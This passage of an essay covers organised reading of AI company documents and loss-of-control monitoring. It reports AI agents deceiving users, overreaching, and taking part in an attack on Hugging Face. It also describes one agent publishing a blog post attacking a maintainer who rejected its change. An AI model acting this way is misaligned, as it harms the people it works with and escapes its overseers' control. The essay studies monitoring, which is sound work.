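If each source has a named reader, everyone knows whose job it is to check it. Other people may then stop looking, so whatever that reader overlooks is likely to stay overlooked. Two readers who each catch 80 per cent of the important passages will together catch 96 per cent, if their mistakes are unrelated. One of the two should preferably be new to the company in question, because Heuer thought newcomers sometimes notice gradual changes that experienced colleagues have missed.

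At least one reader should also start with the sections most people skip. Alibaba's team described the firewall alerts in a subsection about preparing data, and DeepMind's researchers put the Chinchilla constants in an appendix. Someone who reads such sections before the summary doesn't yet know which results the company considers important, so those results are less likely to affect how they interpret the rest.

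Readers then need to tell others what they found, preferably in a few sentences. For ROME, a note in early January 2026 could have given the page number, the advice to check what training servers can connect to, and a warning that the paper doesn't establish why the agent acted. An engineer could have read that in under a minute, and the warning would have kept the finding separate from the more exciting claims that people attached to it in March.

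### Comparing versions

Software can list every difference between two versions of a policy in seconds, leaving a person to decide which ones matter. Deletions are the hardest changes to notice without software, because nothing in the new version marks the gap. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, noticed that Anthropic had removed voluntary safety commitments made under the Biden administration from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. A company may delete a commitment because it has changed its mind or only because it is tidying its website, so a deletion recorded by a tracker is a reason to ask the company, but only weak evidence that its position has changed until it answers.

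This kind of comparison works less well on system cards, because companies largely rewrite them for each model. It is more useful to keep a list of the tests in each card and look for missing tests or models without a card. According to the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a card that covered only Thinking. The writers concluded that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety tests. They later added that Pro models had lacked cards since at least o3-pro, and that other people had already noticed.

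OpenAI had given a reason for not repeating its tests in an earlier case. In its card for GPT-5, it explained that the Pro version was the same model with a setting that does more computing in parallel before it answers. The company considered its results for the ordinary version a good guide to Pro. Someone who had compared the cards would have found this reason, but also grounds to question it. In the o1 card, OpenAI had warned that longer runs might bring out more ability than its tests had found. The Pro setting also adds computing, so the same warning could apply to it.

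### Reviews of system cards

Some people already publish detailed readings of these documents. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz went through a 212-page card and picked out a chart of how often the model refused to help with biological weapons in longer conversations. The refusal rate had fallen from 96 to 88 per cent while the model's knowledge of biology had improved, and the rest of that section of the card did not mention the fall.

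The failure rate had tripled, from 4 to 12 per cent. Whether that is alarming depends on how many conversations were tested for each model, so that number is the next thing to look up. With 50 conversations each, the difference would be 2 failures against 6, which could easily be chance, but with 500 it would be 20 against 60, which would be hard to explain by chance.

Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's usual tests could no longer rule out the next level of ability in AI research, and that the company went ahead based on a survey of its own employees. Claude models had done most of the evaluation, with little human supervision.

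A review like this saves each reader a day's work, but readers then depend on the reviewer's threshold for what to mention. Mowshowitz said that he had made cuts and that "Anything not mentioned wasn't scary", which readers can't check without opening the card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), he concentrated on what was new because he had already reviewed so many cards. That is a sensible use of time, but an unchanged passage can also become important when the models change. For example, readers learn very little from a test that every model now passes, even if the test looks familiar.

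### Permits and satellite images

Readers can check some claims without relying on a company's account of its models. Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, permits and public statements. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment visible from above gives a rough idea of how much power the building can use. Permits for backup generators offer another way to estimate this.

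Suppose a photograph of a data centre's cooling equipment and a permit for its generators both suggest about 300 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, the site can run 150,000 to 200,000 chips. The two sources are separate, so each supports the other. But builders install spare cooling and apply for generators they will not need for years, which makes a site look larger than it is. Neither source shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

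### The Loss of Control Observatory

The largest working example of organised reading covers what users post about AI systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built its Loss of Control Observatory with money from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how it searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting a problem or a shocked reaction, and included a picture or a link to a shared conversation. AI models then did most of the reading:

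| Stage, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Kept by a cheap model with instructions to include borderline cases | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scored at least 5 out of 9 by a stronger model | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The cheap model works like the lenient reader in the signal detection example. Only about one in 205 of the posts it kept was credible. Checking them all would exhaust a human colleague, but another model can do it.

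The 698 incidents include AI systems that openly ignored instructions and systems that hid what they were doing. The most serious, which scored 8, involved an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When the volunteer who maintains it refused the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Another 516 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, which allows partial evidence or minor misbehaviour. The total depends heavily on that minimum, since the observatory would have reported only 182 incidents if it had required a 6.

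The trend is probably more informative than the total. Monthly incidents rose 4.9 times, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7 times, so more talk about misbehaving AI can't explain the whole rise. Greater use of agents could explain it, because companies released several new ones in those months. If people gave agents about five times as many tasks, the number of incidents per task stayed about the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle this without knowing how many interactions went normally, a figure that only the companies have.

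Reports of incidents continued to rise. In August The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's figure. Most had done no significant harm. A Chinese article, Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gave exact counts of 306 for July, 158 for June and 1,664 for the year so far. Translating this article added only precision, but spending the same few minutes on a Chinese company's announcement might add a fact that no English source contains. The article also shows why it helps to check the original, since its headline gives the monthly rise as 93.76 per cent while its text gives the correct figure of 93.67.

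Other collections use different criteria and have very different counts. The AI Incident Database, which covers many kinds of harm and relies heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), fewer than half the observatory's count for July alone. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and none involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence. METR's list is better for judging how bad the worst behaviour has been, but only the observatory collects enough cases, quickly enough, to show a monthly trend in this kind of behaviour, though its data are noisy.

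### The Arcadia Impact study

The observatory covers one public source. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues, working for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, asked what people could learn from other public sources. Their interviewees included AI safety researchers and people who track weapons proliferation, investigate human rights abuses or defend companies from hackers. The interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what a speaker says without identifying the speaker. This encouraged candour, but readers cannot check who held a view or what that person knew.

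The study's main argument about reading concerns framework lock-in, its term for a method of analysis becoming a mindset of the kind Heuer described. Bollinger and colleagues think AI risk analysis is especially vulnerable because its best tools are laboratory tests. People who use these tests can come to assume that a model will behave the same way in a ministry or a hospital, where it works alongside old software and staff who check its work less as they come to trust it. Those who do will study the score tables in a system card but ignore a change in a government contract that gives the same model wider powers. The study rates procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as highly feasible to monitor and moderately valuable.

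The argument is plausible, and ROME fits it, since the important evidence came from a firewall, not a safety test. But the study can't show how often lock-in causes a miss. Its framework, which comes from research on human hackers, could also narrow what readers look for. Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks starting points that later work will have to revise.

They also acknowledge that a small team did the research in twelve weeks alongside other jobs, interviewed people from the communities that were easiest to reach, and had no confirmed case of an AI escaping control to test its ideas against. They conclude that people can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone.

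The study ranks the collection of user transcripts among its top priorities and cites the observatory as proof that the method works. Tommy Shaffer Shane, the lead author of the observatory's paper, was the study's expert adviser and influenced its recommendations. His advice may well have been good, but the two documents are not independent support for the method, because both reflect his opinion.

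### How well AI systems read

To choose a model for scoring posts, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts score 52 posts and then gave the same posts to nine models. They used a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The experts scored 0.70 against each other, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.77 against their joint verdict. Two people's joint verdict is steadier than one person's and so easier to match, so the higher score doesn't mean the model is better than an expert. The test also covered only the scoring stage, so it didn't measure how many real incidents the cheap model discarded among the other 3.2 million posts.

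MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which two reviewers and eight models classified ten incidents in five ways. Several models matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement with each other on the severity of the harm, its cause and the general type of risk. On severity, that level was only 0.31, so it was easy to match. On the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the errors and suggest clearer instructions, after which it reached the human level on all five classifications. But they developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. They plan to hold some incidents back for testing next time.

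Medical researchers have tested a similar task on a larger scale. To write a systematic review, they search thousands of abstracts to find every study that addresses a narrow question. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues reported that otto-SR, a system built on language models, kept 96.7 per cent of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7 per cent for the usual pair of human screeners. Both wrongly kept about 2 per cent of the irrelevant ones. When the team used otto-SR to repeat twelve published reviews, it found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed.

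At those rates, screening 10,000 papers of which 10 matter would flag about 220, including 9.7 of the 10 on average. One in 23 flagged papers would matter, instead of one in 56. Results would probably be worse in AI safety, because nobody can define an important AI paper as precisely as a medical reviewer can specify which studies count, such as randomised trials of one drug in adults. Yuan (2026) argues in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* that AI systems handle explicit text well but not the faint signs of trouble that experienced people sense, though the paper does not test this.

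AI systems have a large advantage over people because they can read everything in full. At $1 per million tokens, reading 10,000 complete papers of 20,000 tokens each costs $200. A model that read *Let It Flow* this way would have reached page 15. To make connections like Swanson's, the model also needs a list of open questions to check each paper against, because reading papers one at a time is not enough.

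Explaining a large body of evidence is harder than sorting it. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues' investigation of an incident in which about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The investigators used AI agents to help examine roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, but these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident.

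Mistakes can also reach the public when nobody checks an AI system's work. The OECD entry on ROME, which includes the stray lawsuit, has a label saying that AI wrote it, as does the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The latter records the observatory's monthly statistics as a single incident and lists injuries to people among the harms. The News International's account of the same figures mentions no injuries.

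### A second screen

In the signal detection example, a second reader with the same error rates cuts the 508 flagged papers to about 33. That reader keeps 9 × 0.90 ≈ 8 of the important papers and 499.5 × 0.05 ≈ 25 of the false alarms, so about one in four of the remaining papers is important.

The gain shrinks if the two readers share mistakes. Suppose that the second reader repeats the first one's verdict in some fraction c of cases and judges independently in the rest. The chance of keeping a false alarm is then c + (1 − c) × 0.05, which rises quickly with c:

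| How often the second reader repeats the first | Papers left | Important papers | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33 | 8.1 | 1 in 4 |
| One time in four | 152 | 8.3 | 1 in 18 |
| Half the time | 271 | 8.6 | 1 in 32 |
| Always | 508 | 9.0 | 1 in 56 |

Even if the second reader repeats the first only one time in four, the pile is more than four times as large as with independent readers.

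AI models probably overlap by at least that much. The nine models in the observatory's test gave nearly the same scores when they saw the same posts again, so running one model twice adds almost nothing as a second screen. Averaging the scores of two different models didn't help either. The best pair, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 alone. The two models may have shared errors, or GPT-5.4 may have been weaker, but 52 posts are too few to tell. The four models that did worse than chance on the EU's risk levels came from three companies, which suggests that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

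A security engineer and a language model are likely to overlap less, especially if they read different material. The model could read each paper in full and extract any passage where developers describe something they did not expect. The engineer could then judge the passages without seeing the model's opinion.

A second reader who sees only the flagged papers can't recover an important paper that the first reader missed. To catch it, the group has to show both readers everything and keep whatever either one flags. If the readers make mistakes independently, this finds 9.9 of the 10 important papers on average, but leaves about 974 false alarms. Two AI systems could do this cheaply. A person who also flags 90 per cent of important papers and 5 per cent of the rest could then cut the pile to about 58 papers, 8.9 of them important. The group would study 25 more papers than the 33 above and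 find, on average, almost one more important paper.

### Checking the screen and limiting its side effects

The screen has to be tested, but reading a random sample of the rejected papers is a weak test when important papers are so rare. If a group reads 300 rejected papers and finds no important ones, it can be fairly sure only that fewer than 1 per cent of the rejects are important. With about 9,500 rejects, that could still mean about 95 missed papers.

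A better way for the organisers to test the screen is to add a worrying paragraph to copies of 50 ordinary papers and count how many it catches. If it catches 45, its true hit rate for such passages is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. The test covers only dangers the organisers thought of, so the group still needs a few people who read whatever they like.

More reading will also produce more false alarms, and a group that publishes them all will soon lose its audience. A group can instead keep its list of flagged passages private and publish a note only after a person has read the original passage and looked for an ordinary explanation. This might delay each note by a day.

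Dependence on the companies is harder to fix. They decide what goes into a card, and careful reading can't supply what they left out. In the Hugging Face investigation, major findings came only after OpenAI provided more complete data. A less obvious dependence arises when Claude models do most of the testing for a system card and an outside group then uses Claude to read it, because Claude could miss the same problem both times. The group should use another company's model to read that card and have a person read the most important sections. It should also avoid depending on the companies for income. Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the industry the single most valuable change for independent monitoring.

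Organised reading may also draw attention to something dangerous that few people had noticed. Obscurity protects such findings less than it once did, because anyone who wants to misuse them can run the same search for a few hundred dollars. But that search would return hundreds of papers, and a public note identifying the dangerous one would save them from having to sort through the rest. The group should report a finding privately if it is mainly useful for causing harm. The ROME finding did not need to be reported privately, because an attacker would have learned nothing new from it.
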